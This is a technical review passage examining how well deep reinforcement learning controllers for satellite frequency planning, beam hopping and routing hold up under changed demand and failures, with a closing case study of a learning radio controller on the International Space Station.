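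Larger constellations changed the ranking of the agents. For each type of agent, the table shows the better of the versions with and without lookahead, where the researchers tested both. All use the step-by-step reward and a discount factor of 0.1, and each was trained on the same number of beams it was tested on.

| Beams | Groups × slots | Random | Grid agent | Tetris-like agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
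| 100 | 4 × 20 | 83.5 | 99.8 | 95.8 |
| 500 | 16 × 80 | 429.9 | 328.1 | 478.9 |
| 1,000 | 20 × 100 | 799.7 | not reported | 962.3 |
| 2,000 | 20 × 100 | 1,137.7 | not reported | 1,746.0 |

At 500 beams, the grid agent has 1,280 cells to choose from and places about 100 fewer beams than random choice. Garau Luis and colleagues attribute this to the number of actions and a poor balance between exploring new ones and exploiting known ones. The training algorithm also starts to matter at the largest size, 2,000 beams. There, a policy-gradient method scored 1,139.0, practically the same as random choice, while Q-learning with the same network design scored 1,746.0.

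They conclude that DRL is an adequate method for the problem, based on success rates between 85 and 99 per cent. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the availability figures operators work to. If a failed placement puts a beam out of service until the next plan, and failures affect all beams equally often, a success rate of 99.8 per cent would put each beam out of service for 17.5 hours a year, nearly twice ITU's 2008 allowance for all equipment faults. The 500-beam agent's rate of 95.8 per cent would mean about 370 hours. A failed placement also breaks a constraint, so if the operator leaves the beam on, it may interfere with another one.

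### Doubled and quadrupled demand

The researchers tested the trained agents, unchanged, on beams whose average bandwidth demand was two or four times higher than in training. Numbers in brackets show the lead over random choice.

| Policy | Same demand | Doubled | Quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 beams** | | | |
| Grid, with lookahead | 99.8 (+16.3) | 84.9 (+3.6) | 52.6 (−19.3) |
| Grid, without lookahead | 95.6 (+12.1) | 84.4 (+3.1) | 65.3 (−6.6) |
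| Random | 83.5 | 81.3 | 71.9 |
| **500 beams** | | | |
| Tetris-like, with lookahead | 461.6 (+31.7) | 453.0 (+53.0) | 249.0 (+22.0) |
| Tetris-like, without lookahead | 478.9 (+49.0) | 434.0 (+34.0) | 337.0 (+110.0) |
| Random | 429.9 | 400.0 | 227.0 |

The 100-beam agent that performed best at normal demand was the worst policy in its group at quadrupled demand, so an engineer could not have relied on scores at normal demand to choose a controller for higher demand. The lookahead layer is a likely reason, since higher demand fills it with values that were rare or absent in training, but the study did not isolate the cause.

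At 500 beams, the agents beat random choice throughout. The lead of the agent without lookahead shrinks from 49 beams to 34 at doubled demand and then grows to 110, while the share of beams it places falls from 95.8 per cent to 86.8 and then 67.4. The lead grows because random choice worsens even faster, which does not help customers on the 163 beams the agent leaves unplaced. The lead over random choice is a fair measure of whether an agent has learned something useful, but it does not measure service.

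The demand test cannot show whether the tetris-like action space is more robust than the grid, because it used grid agents only with 100 beams and tetris-like agents only with 500, so the action space, the number of beams and the size of the grid all changed together. Garau Luis and colleagues themselves point to the larger search space, and to the fact that the tetris-like agent moved beams between groups 2.5 times as often as within them. The tetris-like space could plausibly be more robust, because an agent that stops moving beams and always calls "new" becomes the random policy, whereas a failing grid agent can keep choosing bad cells. This does not guarantee a minimum level of performance, as some tetris-like agents in the 72-way comparison fell far below random choice.

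In his doctoral thesis, *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Systems in Real-World Environments* (2023), Garau Luis states that the 99.8 per cent design "falls short" on both large constellations and non-stationarity, and that other designs can be robust against them. His supporting figure, 87.3 per cent at 2,000 beams, concerns only size. At quadrupled demand, the best agent in the 2020 test placed about two-thirds of the beams.

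### How much of the loss was avoidable

If N is the number of beams, A the number an agent places and O the largest number that any planner could place, the shortfall splits into two parts:

N − A = (N − O) + (O − A)

Of the drop in performance, N − O comes from the harder problem and O − A from a poor policy. The demand test does not provide O. A random-choice baseline can't replace it, because random placement gets worse as beams get wider for reasons specific to random placement. In the 500-beam case, random choice loses 203 beams between normal and quadrupled demand, while the agent without lookahead loses 142. If the random baseline's loss measured the added difficulty, the agent's policy would have had to improve as conditions moved away from its training.

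The table gives a lower bound on O, since the optimum must be at least as high as the best score any policy achieved. For 100 beams at quadrupled demand, random choice placed 71.9, so O is at least 71.9. The lookahead agent left 47.4 beams unplaced. At least 19.3 of these were due to its policy, and at most 28.1 were due to the harder problem. At doubled demand, the same agent left 15.1 beams unplaced and no other policy did better, so its policy could be anywhere from poor to optimal. The same is true of the better 500-beam agent, which failed to place 163 beams.

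In more recent work on a related problem, *Non-Contiguous Channel Allocation in Multi-Beam Satellites*, Gaudry and Mak-Hau (2026) assign frequency channels to carriers, the individual signals within beams. They also calculate an upper bound on the number of carriers any plan could admit, which helps show how many refusals were avoidable. One of their bounds assumes the smallest demands, the least harmful overlaps and the most tolerant receivers. If k carriers don't fit even then, no real set of k carriers will. In one test with 100 carriers, their method admitted 99 and the bound was also 99, so the single refusal was unavoidable. In a test with dense interference, it admitted 64 against a bound of 82, so up to 18 of the 36 refusals might have been avoidable.

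The 2020 study also simplifies interference by checking beams in pairs. Interference adds up, and Gaudry and Mak-Hau note that carriers that are compatible in pairs can still exceed a receiver's tolerance when they all transmit. Some beams that Garau Luis and colleagues counted as successes could therefore fail a stricter check. Wider beams overlap more, so this error would probably grow with demand.

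### What the test and its averages leave out

The test covers distribution shift but not drift, and every plan starts from an empty grid. In a network where demand rises during the day, the controller would start from a plan already in use, and any improvement might force customers to change frequency mid-connection. The researchers point out that their agent could start from a partly filled grid, but the demand test doesn't include that case.

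The study averages over eight parallel simulations and reports no spread for the demand test. Individual plans do vary, since the 2,000-beam plan chosen as an illustration has 1,766 successful beams, 20 more than the average. All 72 scores in the design comparison have the decimals that result from dividing a whole number by eight, which suggests that each score rests on only eight plans. In that case, a score of 99.8 means that 798 of 800 beams succeeded. The two failures could have occurred in one plan or in two, and they could have affected a remote clinic or a holiday home. Even eight flawless plans would establish only, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 31 per cent of plans contain a violation.

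Members of the same group later studied aircraft, ships and lorries whose movements are partly unpredictable, and reported more measures of performance. *Dynamic Frequency Assignment for Mobile Users in Multibeam Satellite Constellations* (Casadesus-Vila, Garau-Luis and colleagues, 2024) used conventional linear programming and gave the share of users served, its standard deviation over ten runs, the power consumed and the number of reassignments during operation. With 330 users and high uncertainty, a plan with no precautions served 99.0 per cent of users, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Keeping a fifth of the spectrum in reserve raised the share served to 100.0 per cent after rounding, but took about 40 per cent more power than a plan made with perfect information. An operator can use these figures to weigh better service against higher power use, but the 2020 results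 do not show what robustness would require.

### Four remedies and what each would have to show

Garau Luis and colleagues propose broader training data, an algorithm that repairs the agent's plan, an ensemble of specialised agents, and regular retraining. They did not test any of these against the higher demand.

Broader training would include episodes with high demand, and the state would have to tell the agent which conditions it is in. In the study, half of the 72 agents were trained on 200 beams in the same small grid, which crowds it roughly as much as doubled demand would. This brought no significant benefit, but the researchers tested those agents only on 100 beams at normal demand, where any added robustness had little chance to show. To support a service requirement, an operator would have to declare the highest demand the controller must handle and test up to that limit, including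 the levels in between. Success at four times the training demand would not show that the controller is reliable at five times. Showing that fewer than one plan in 1,000 contains a violation takes about 3,000 independent plans without one at every level tested, which is practical in a simulator with a fast network.

A repair algorithm takes the agent's plan and corrects the beams in conflict. It was expected to handle 1 to 15 per cent of beams. At quadrupled demand the agents left between a third and a half of all beams in conflict, so the repair algorithm would have to do much of the planning itself, under the same time limit. The cited example combines DRL with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by recombining and altering them. It comes from an earlier thesis, *A Comparison of artificial intelligence algorithms for dynamic power allocation*, in which Garau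 Luis (2020) compared nine methods and found the combination the most robust overall. But when live data differed greatly from the training data, which is when repair is most needed, both DRL and the combination could perform inadequately, and a genetic algorithm on its own might be the best choice.

A repair method that doesn't rely on the quality of the learned plan looks more promising. In *Frequency Plan Design for Multibeam Satellite Constellations Using Linear Programming*, Garau-Luis, Aliaga and colleagues (2022) criticise the 2020 agent for not always satisfying every constraint. They use integer programming, which searches for the best combination of whole-number choices under explicit constraints. Their method can start from an invalid plan, correct the violations and, if necessary, switch beams off. An operator would then know that the final plan obeys the listed constraints, whatever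 the network proposed. But the method is slow. With 1,060 beams, it took 10 to 46 minutes on a 20-core server to settle on a plan, although it had doubled the allocated bandwidth after two to six minutes. Those runs started from a simple rule-based plan, not a learned one. Tests of a complete repair stage would have to start from the agent's worst plans and show that the stage removes every violation, switches off only a tolerable number of beams and finishes within a guaranteed time.

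An ensemble divides the conditions among several agents, perhaps one for quiet periods and one for busy ones. *RL-based Joint Coverage and Beam Optimization of High Altitude Platform Systems* (2026), a study of antennas on aircraft-like platforms in the stratosphere, found that several policies adapted better than one when traffic followed a repeating pattern. Repeating traffic is a favourable case because developers know in advance which conditions to train for. An operator would also need evidence of how often the selection mechanism picks the wrong agent, how fast it switches, and what it does when demand suits none of the agents. For that last case, it needs a fallback that does not depend on training.

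The authors consider retraining on data from operation good practice whichever other remedy an operator adopts. But the old policy keeps running until the update, and at quadrupled demand the 100-beam agent would have done worse than random choice throughout that time. The operator would have to show that service stays acceptable until the new version is deployed, and that the new version still works if demand falls back.

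### Later studies

Garau Luis and colleagues wrote that analyses like their demand test were uncommon in DRL papers on specific applications. Even after their result, *Toward Agile and Cooperative LEO Satellite Beam-Hopping Networks* (2026), an overview of networks that switch beams rapidly between places, calls learning-based methods suitable for "highly non-stationary environments". It lists training effort and limited interpretability as drawbacks.

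The omission persists in new experiments. In *Interference-Graph-Aided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Beam Hopping LEO Satellite Networks*, Yuan, Yang and Zhang (2026) trained a controller for 8 beams that serve 32 areas and evaluated it on 100 episodes with each of three random seeds. Their controller met demand in 98.4 per cent of cases, against 73.2 per cent for the best existing method they compared. They varied the number of beams active at once and a setting of the method, but took test traffic from the same model as training traffic, so the results don't measure how the controller would perform if demand doubled.

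## Why studies of satellite controllers seldom test changed conditions

Researchers have built far more prototype DRL controllers than operators have put into service. In their 2021 review, Garau-Luis and colleagues attribute this to prototypes working in scenarios their designers selected, whereas operators need controllers that work in all the conditions in which the operators have promised service. The same mismatch helps to explain why few satellite studies, unlike the 2020 frequency-assignment study, raise demand after training.

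### The operation space

A diagram in the review sorts the scenarios of a real task into overlapping sets. The problem space contains everything that can happen in the real world. The known problem space, K, contains what designers and operators know about before deployment. The operation space, O, contains the scenarios in which the controller must perform well for the deployment to succeed. Each prototype has its own set, G, of scenarios it can handle.

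Rain, doubled demand and the loss of a gateway all belong to a satellite network's K. Its O follows largely from contracts. A promise of availability also covers hours with faults that nobody foresaw, so O can extend beyond K. Researchers usually pick their scenarios from the overlap of O and K. Garau-Luis and colleagues argue that the part of O outside G is what slows deployment. It has two components:

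O \ G = [(O ∩ K) \ G] ∪ [(O \ K) \ G]

The backslash means "without". Testers can measure the first component by simulating known conditions. They cannot write scenarios to cover the second, because nobody knows what it contains, so the operator needs a fallback that does not depend on anyone foreseeing the problem.

Some tasks have a small O. The review's example is a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube after training in a simulator with randomised physical properties. That training almost certainly covered everything the hand had to do. Groups that trained cars and mobile robots in a similar way kept their real-world tests to tightly controlled conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that the more mature systems mostly walk or navigate on the ground, where the dynamics are fairly stable and easy to simulate.

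The diagram does not weight scenarios, so a nightly traffic peak and a fault that occurs once in twenty years each count as one scenario in O. An operator would have to add how often each scenario occurs and how much harm a failure would do before using the diagram to set requirements.

The review argues that application researchers often measure success by performance on specific scenarios, which encourages them to tailor controllers to those scenarios. Suppose a paper's test conditions make up 70 per cent of operating hours. Controller A serves 98 per cent of demand in those conditions and 60 per cent in the remaining hours, while controller B serves 94 per cent all the time. A would score four percentage points higher in the paper, but over all operating hours it would average 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 60 = 86.6 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for B.

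General DRL research, which is not tied to one application, does not fill the gap. Garau-Luis and colleagues found five weaknesses in it:

- Most test problems involve robots, although some allocation and design problems may be simpler.
- Researchers usually study one difficulty at a time.
- They seldom follow up simulations with tests on real systems.
- They give operators little help in choosing between methods.
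- They generally ignore operation after deployment. The review found no work aimed directly at keeping a deployed agent's behaviour stable indefinitely.

### Nine papers from 2025 and 2026

The review does not count how many application papers leave out changed conditions. Nine recent satellite papers illustrate current practice, but they are not a survey and can't support a percentage. Three of them can be compared in detail. *Beam Hopping Low Earth Orbit Satellite Resource Allocation for Differentiated Services* (2026) presents BRIDGE, a controller that decides every 10 milliseconds which places a satellite's eight beams should serve and at what power. In *Queue-Aware and Resilient Routing in LEO Satellite Networks Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liaq, Tajeri and Hu (2026) trained a controller that forwards data between satellites. In *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt*, Li (2026) divided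 bandwidth among 19 beams. All three studies used only simulation.

| | BRIDGE | Liaq and colleagues | Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied in tests | Demand, available power, errors in one input | Background traffic | Three new traffic patterns, during continued training |
| Equipment failure simulated | No | No | No |
| Fallback | None reported | None | Recommended, not tested |

BRIDGE's developers varied demand from 1.5 to 4 Gbit/s and available power from 150 to 350 W. It is unclear whether they tested one trained network across the whole range or retrained it for each setting, so the results can't count as a test of demand shift. They also gave the network values for link gain, the strength of the radio path to each user, that were up to 10 per cent too high or too low, and chose the errors to mislead it as much as possible. The network's reward barely changed, which they attribute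 partly to its other inputs, such as queue lengths and user positions. But a 10 per cent error is only about half a decibel, whereas a 3 dB rain fade since the last report on a link would make the reported gain twice the true one.

Liaq and colleagues criticise many earlier studies for ignoring failed satellites and changing traffic. Their own controller receives a resilience score from 0 to 1 for each link, which represents confidence that the link will last long enough to forward a packet. They simulated 1,584 satellites and varied the background traffic, but never disabled a link or a satellite. The experiment therefore measures whether the controller picks links with good scores, but not whether data still arrives after a link breaks.

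The learned controller did worse than Dijkstra's algorithm, a conventional shortest-path method that used information about the whole network, even on the resilience score. Average delay was 49.31 milliseconds for the learned controller and 38.54 for Dijkstra's algorithm. The learned controller's advantage is lower overhead, about half that of Dijkstra's algorithm when Dijkstra's recalculates routes every five seconds. Each satellite also keeps learning from local data, so the controllers in service would gradually diverge from the one tested.

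Li does study changing conditions. Traffic in the simulator switches between urban, maritime, disaster and mixed patterns, and later to new patterns such as a burst of messages from many small devices. A separate module detects each switch and adjusts the weights in the reward, for instance to penalise outages more heavily during a disaster. On the new patterns, nearly constant weights gave 342.1 Mbit/s, while weights tuned to each pattern gave only 103.3 Mbit/s, with a standard deviation of 96.8. Li attributes this to the training algorithm, which estimates future rewards and must start again after every change of weights because its estimates are then wrong. The policy was training throughout, so these figures describe learning during a change, and a frozen policy might do better or worse.

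Li recommends a rule-based method for emergencies, which would take over if the module's weights left a set range. That check would catch an abnormal reward but not an abnormal bandwidth allocation, because the policy itself has no fallback.

The other six papers represent change in several ways. *Interference-Graph-Aided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Beam Hopping LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) draws each area's demand from a base level plus a random peak. *Topology-Aware Cooperative Beam-Hopping Scheduling for Efficient Resource Allocation in LEO Satellite Systems* (2026) uses random arrivals at a rate that reflects population and economic activity. In both, demand varies constantly but the rules that generate it are fixed, so the environment remains stationary. *SatQNet* (2026), on routing in quantum networks that use satellites, goes further by applying a trained model to network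 graphs outside its training set. A graph can represent a failed satellite as a missing node, so this kind of test could cover failures if the new graphs included them.

Three routing papers combine the learned component with conventional elements. *Reinforcement Learning for Opportunistic Routing in Software-Defined LEO-Terrestrial Systems* (2026) uses learning to supplement an established link-scoring rule and to exploit the nearly periodic changes that orbits produce. *Hybrid Table-Assisted and RL-Based Dynamic Routing for NGSO Satellite Networks* (2025) combines learning with routing tables. *QoS- and Physics-Aware Routing in Optical LEO Satellite Networks* (2025) removes physically impossible links from the policy's options, which prevents one kind of error under any traffic. The rule and the tables might also serve as fallbacks, but they would need testing in that role.

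### Possible causes

There is good evidence for several factors that might discourage testing under changed conditions, but the claim that they explain why such tests are rare is mostly inference.

Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gym4ReaL* that current benchmarks tend to use idealised, fully observable and stationary environments. Li likewise writes that satellite scheduling methods typically fix the reward, inputs and actions at training time. Researchers who start from standard software would have to write extra code to make the rules change, and presumably many don't.

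Studies may seldom test changed conditions partly because traffic data is private, but the evidence is partial and this inference is not very strong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Continuous Power Allocation in High Throughput Satellites* (Garau Luis, Guerster and colleagues, 2019) used demand data from SES, while several papers in the sample rely on synthetic demand. Anyone can double synthetic demand, but outsiders can't easily find out which changes are realistic. Even SES's data covered only 48 hours, too short to show seasonal changes.

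Limited simulation software may be one reason studies seldom test changed conditions, but this is only an inference. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) uses an open-source simulator that models traffic, forwarding, queues, transmission and propagation; equipment faults are not listed. *Joint Geometric and QoS-Aware Routing in Optical LEO Satellite Networks via DRL* (2026) reports that earlier link models were simplified, for example with static capacities. However, the open-source simulator already treats the constellation as a graph whose links change over time, so removing a satellite should take little work.

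The review attributes the lack of such tests to papers being published for their gains on benchmarks. This is a judgement, not a finding based on a count of papers. BRIDGE reports its results in the usual format, with energy-efficiency gains of 6.32 to 98.68 per cent over six other methods. A failure test adds nothing to such a list if every method does badly, and may make the new method look worse if it does worst. It is an inference that researchers leave the test out for this reason.

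*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) left out two well-known algorithms because of the environmental impact of running thousands more experiments. The computation needed for training can explain why researchers don't retrain under many conditions, but it is a poor explanation for not testing a finished policy. BRIDGE needs 1.56 million arithmetic operations per decision. An hour of simulated operation takes 360,000 decisions, or about 560 billion operations, which a modern graphics processor can perform in less than a second. Running the simulator takes longer, but the policy doesn't need retraining.

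**Researchers have no agreed measure of performance after deployment.** The review documents as an open question which scenarios and performance indicators could show that a controller remains usable over time and reveal when it degrades. Journals and customers can hardly require a measure that nobody has defined, though their influence on what researchers test is again an inference.

**Distance from operators.** Studies may seldom test changed conditions because researchers have too little contact with satellite operators, though this is an inference. Garau-Luis and colleagues document a mismatch between prototypes and operators' needs, but do not show that closer contact would remove it. Their group worked with the operator SES and ran the 2020 demand test, which fits this explanation. But the group's 2019 study also used SES's data, and it tested only the day after the training day.

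### When demand is just part of the state

A satellite engineer could object that none of this is non-stationarity. Demand is an input to the controller, so higher demand is just another state, and a good policy already specifies the right response to it.

The objection is correct for the 2019 study. The controller set the power of 30 beams on a simulated geostationary satellite every two minutes. Its inputs were current demand, demand at the two previous steps and the best power settings for those steps. Unserved data did not wait in a queue, and the chosen power had no effect on later demand. The best power for a given demand was therefore always the same, however often that demand occurred, so even years of drift in demand would not make the best policy outdated. The researchers calculated the best power directly from the equations for the radio link and used it to judge the controller.

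The network learned from 720 samples, covering one day of demand, and then ran on the next day's 720. It served all demand in the second day's first peak but not in the next peak, and in quiet periods it used about 30 per cent of maximum power when 20 would have been enough. The network also fell short repeatedly during training, so the new data was not the only cause. But the results of ten training runs differed more from each other on the second day, as one would expect when a network has to extrapolate.

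The objection fails when an action affects later customers. Suppose a beam has one free channel. The controller can give it to an ordinary customer for two minutes, for a reward of 1, or keep it free for an emergency call that may arrive in the next minute and would earn a reward of 5. If q is the probability of such a call and the discount factor is 0.9, keeping the channel free is worth 0.9 × 5 × q. This is 0.45 at q = 0.1, so the controller should accept the ordinary customer, but 1.35 at q = 0.3, so it should wait. The best action differs even though present demand is the same. Including demand in the state does not solve this unless the controller can also work out q, for instance from a long enough history.

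Even where the objection holds, the training data has to cover the states that will occur. If each of 30 beams had only two demand levels, low and high, there would be 2^30 combinations, more than a billion. Many would never occur, because neighbouring beams get busy together. But a new airline route or a disaster can produce combinations missing from a set of 720 samples, or even a set of a million.

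Engineers could also add failures to the state, with an input that is 0 while a satellite works and 1 after it fails. In an ordinary network, training adjusts each of the input's weights in proportion to the input's value. If no satellite fails during training, the input is always 0 and its weights stay at their random starting values. When a satellite later fails, the input becomes 1 and adds these random weights to the calculation. The state then records the failure, but the policy has not learned to respond to it. To make the objection convincing, developers would have to show how many training and test cases lie in each part of the operation space, including combinations of high demand and failed equipment.

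### What happened when researchers changed the environment

Researchers studying DRL in general had demonstrated the danger by 2020. In *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, published in a journal in 2021, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two leading algorithms on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. They trained the algorithms for 30,000 episodes with five random seeds each.

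In one experiment, researchers trained policies in an unchanging simulator, then altered a physical property such as the pole's length, the friction of the ground or the damping in a joint. In many cases the trained policy failed completely. The researchers next varied the properties from episode to episode during training, either at random or in a cycle that imitated gradual wear followed by repair. The narrowest range for the pole was 0.9 to 1.1 times its normal length, and the widest was 0.3 to 3 times. Policies learned more slowly as the range of a property widened.

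They also combined several difficulties. The easy version had short delays, a little noise, sensors that occasionally froze or dropped out, and small physical changes. Each of these alone left performance close to the best possible. The table gives one algorithm's average scores, out of a maximum of about 1,000.

| Task | No difficulties | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
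| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

These policies trained with the difficulties present, so the scores measure how hard the combined task is to learn, not how a policy responds to conditions absent from its training. The scores also come from two algorithms, neither designed for such conditions, and later methods may do better. Still, the results show why testing delay, noise and changed dynamics separately would not be enough for a satellite controller that will face all three in one storm.

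Later benchmarks use finer categories. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes shifts in observations, transitions, initial states, rewards and the way a policy's actions are carried out. In a satellite network, these could be, respectively, frozen telemetry, a failed transmitter, a half-filled frequency plan at start-up, new customer priorities and a command that arrives late. Testing a controller under doubled demand does not cover any of these examples.

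*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) tested how well learned controllers of computing resources transfer between workloads. PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, was trained on a randomly varying load and then run unchanged on others. It never missed the service target on constant, periodic or steadily rising loads, but violations rose to 13.7 on bursty loads and 19.1 on sudden spikes. A well-tuned conventional rule performed better than many of the learned controllers. The study attributes this to the rule being a fixed function of current processor use, with no training data to overfit. But a frozen network is also a fixed function, and the rule had to be tuned too. A likelier reason is that a simple rule based on one input behaves predictably at new values. Standard learning algorithms were competitive with rules in Salaorni and colleagues' experiments, however, so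 the outcome probably depends a good deal on the task and the tuning.

### What the remedies guarantee

Randomised training maximises a policy's average return over a chosen range of conditions. It does not guarantee performance outside that range, and a policy with a good average can still perform badly in some conditions within it. Suppose policy A delivers 100 units of traffic at normal demand and 40 in a surge, while policy B delivers 80 and 70. If nine in ten training episodes have normal demand, A averages 94 and B 79, so training favours A.

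A robust decision process would choose B. Instead of one transition function, the designer specifies a set 𝒫 of possible ones, and the policy maximises its return under the worst of them:

J(π) = min over p in 𝒫 of E_p[r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …]

If the calculation is exact and the real system lies in 𝒫, the policy's expected return will be at least J(π). This guarantee covers only the average over many runs, and any single run can still fail. Training a neural network only approximates the worst case, so the calculation is not exact. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also note that such policies are often too cautious. In the example, B gives up 20 units whenever demand is normal, which is nearly all the time.

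Change detection leaves the policy alone and watches the incoming data. Li used a method called CUSUM, which keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − δ)

Here x_t is the latest measurement, μ the recent mean and δ a tolerance for ordinary fluctuations. An alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. With δ = 6, h = 30 and a mean over the previous ten steps (the window length Li used), a jump in demand from 100 to 120 raises S to 14, 26 and then 36, so the alarm sounds at the third step. If demand instead rises by 1 at every step, it stays 5.5 above the recent mean. That is within the tolerance, so S stays at zero and no alarm sounds, even after demand has doubled. A second detector with a fixed reference level would catch the slow rise. An alarm doesn't restore service, so it is useful only if the operator has a tested response.

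Continual learning lets the policy itself adapt, but the policy may adapt too slowly or get worse along the way, as Li's tuned weights did. Meta-learning tries to shorten the delay by training a controller to adapt from little data, but its success depends on the new task resembling those in training. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) reports that a meta-learned traffic-light controller did worse the further traffic moved from its training mix, and that retraining from scratch gave better results in the synthetic scenarios. Meta-learning therefore also needs training that covers the kinds of change that may occur.

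An ensemble can handle any condition that at least one of its members can handle, provided that the operator picks the right member each time. Garau-Luis and colleagues think building an ensemble may be easier than building one controller for the whole operation space, but warn that the cost could be prohibitive if every member needs individual tailoring. Members can also share a gap in their training. If one agent trained on quiet days and another on busy days, but both always had every gateway available, neither has learned what to do when a gateway fails. According to the review, DRL may never cover some parts of the operation space, and operators could use other decision-making methods there.

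## Two controllers used in changing conditions: a Space Station radio and a stratospheric balloon

Two research teams have used learned controllers in changing real-world conditions, though neither system still operates. In 2017 and 2018, a controller adjusted a radio link between the International Space Station and the ground, and it kept learning during use. From 2019, another controller steered the balloons of Loon, an Alphabet company that supplied internet connections from the stratosphere, but it had finished learning before take-off.

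### The radio's settings and objectives

NASA's Space Communications and Navigation (SCaN) Testbed was a set of three software-defined radios outside the Space Station, and most of their functions could be reprogrammed in orbit. For an earlier experiment, experts had written a table that gave the best modulation and coding for each measured signal strength. *Implementation of a Space Communications Cognitive Engine*, by Hackett, Bilén and colleagues, explains that the table considers only error rate and throughput. Researchers from Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI), Penn State and NASA wanted a controller that could balance six objectives and learn good settings from the link itself.

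The learner chose a combination of settings for each transmission. Modulation determines how many bits each radio symbol carries, from two to five. The coding rate is the share of those bits that carry data, while the rest help the receiver correct errors. The symbol rate is the number of symbols per second, and the roll-off factor sets how much bandwidth the signal takes beyond the minimum. The transmitter could also add up to 10 dB of power. In simulations by Ferreira, Paffenroth and colleagues (*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning–based Deep Neural Networks for Cognitive Space Communications*), the learner had more than 30,400 combinations to choose from.

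Ferreira (2017), in *SRML*, a doctoral dissertation from the project, gives formulas for the objectives. With R symbols a second, b bits per symbol, coding rate c and roll-off factor β,

throughput = R b c

bandwidth = R (1 + β)

At a million symbols a second, two bits per symbol and a coding rate of 1/2 give 1 Mbit/s. Five bits and a coding rate of 9/10 give 4.5 Mbit/s in the same bandwidth, but the receiver then needs a much stronger signal to tell the symbols apart. The other objectives are few bit errors, high spectral efficiency (throughput per unit of bandwidth), high power efficiency and low extra power consumption. The reward is a weighted sum of all six, each scaled to between 0 and 1. Operators choose the weights to suit the mission, as in these examples from the dissertation:

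| Mission | Throughput | Bit errors | Bandwidth | Spectral efficiency | Power efficiency | Extra power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimedia | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Power saving | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Emergency | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

A weighted sum cannot guarantee a usable link. Throughput in these formulas counts the bits transmitted, whether or not they arrive intact, so only the bit-error term reflects corruption. With the power-saving weights, a setting that corrupted every packet would lower the score by at most 0.05 out of a maximum of 1. An operator who cannot tolerate such corruption would need a separate hard limit on errors, like the limits on interference.

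### How the networks screened trial settings

The discount factor was zero, because any setting can follow any other and the team saw no need to plan ahead. The learner's estimate Q of a setting's score simply moves a fraction α of the way towards the latest result r:

Q ← Q + α (r − Q)

To find better settings, the learner has to try some whose results it does not know, and on a working link a poor trial can cost real data. Learning also takes much longer as the number of possible settings grows, as Mary, Koivunen and Moy (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Physical Layer Communications*, point out. Ferreira and colleagues' solution, "virtual exploration", tries the settings on neural networks first:

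1. The learner transmits with various settings and records their scores. In an example in the dissertation, this takes 200 packets.
2. Twenty networks train on the records until they can predict a setting's score.
3. When the learner wants to explore, the networks predict the score of every possible setting, and the software averages the 20 predictions.
4. Settings below 95 per cent of the highest predicted score count as bad. The learner rejects them and transmits with a random setting from the rest.

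Using only the average discards information about how much the 20 networks disagree. Wide disagreement would suggest that the records contain few examples similar to the proposed setting, and the controller could have used it to choose settings more cautiously.

Ferreira and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each arrangement, on a link from a geostationary satellite under a constant clear sky. In one arrangement the learner explored half the time. In the other, the probability of exploring fell from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/250, then started again. In the table, a trial is poor if it scored 0.56 or less. The last column is the share of packets used for exploring multiplied by the share of those trials that were poor.

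| Exploration | Screening | Packets spent exploring | Poor trials among them | Poor trials among all packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | No | 50.7% | 67% | 34% |
| Half the time | Yes | 50.6% | 18% | 9% |
| Falling probability | No | 3.1% | 75% | 2.3% |
| Falling probability | Yes | 3.2% | 2% | 0.06% |

Reducing how often the learner explored cut the number of poor trials more than screening did, and doing both worked best. Settings that waste power also score badly, so a poor score does not necessarily mean a lost packet. A genetic algorithm found better settings than the learner, but spent 66 per cent of its time on settings that scored between 0.18 and 0.26. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee any particular level of performance either.

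Constant conditions were a weak test for a controller meant to cope with change. In a simulated pass of a low-orbit satellite in Ferreira's dissertation, one fixed setting scored about the same throughout, while the score of another with a different coding rate and roll-off factor varied abruptly. Old scores therefore become unreliable as conditions change. A second version of the learner takes the measured signal strength as an input, and an additional group of networks uses that measurement to propose the best setting for current conditions.

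This version trains on up to 200 recent records and regularly discards the oldest 50. If the score drops by more than 0.5 while the setting stays the same, the learner erases its records and explores for 200 packets. It also picks from the bad settings in 5 per cent of its trials, presumably to find wrong predictions. IEEE reports an average accuracy of 80 per cent across six mission profiles but does not define accuracy. The dissertation's simulations, with ten runs per mission, covered only the smooth change in signal strength as the satellite crosses a clear sky.

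### From the laboratory to the Space Station

The real equipment allowed fewer choices than the simulation. Hackett and colleagues kept the symbol rate constant because the broadcasting standard they used requires it. If the other settings keep their simulated ranges, about 920 combinations remain. They also limited jumps in power because the ground receiver could not follow large ones.

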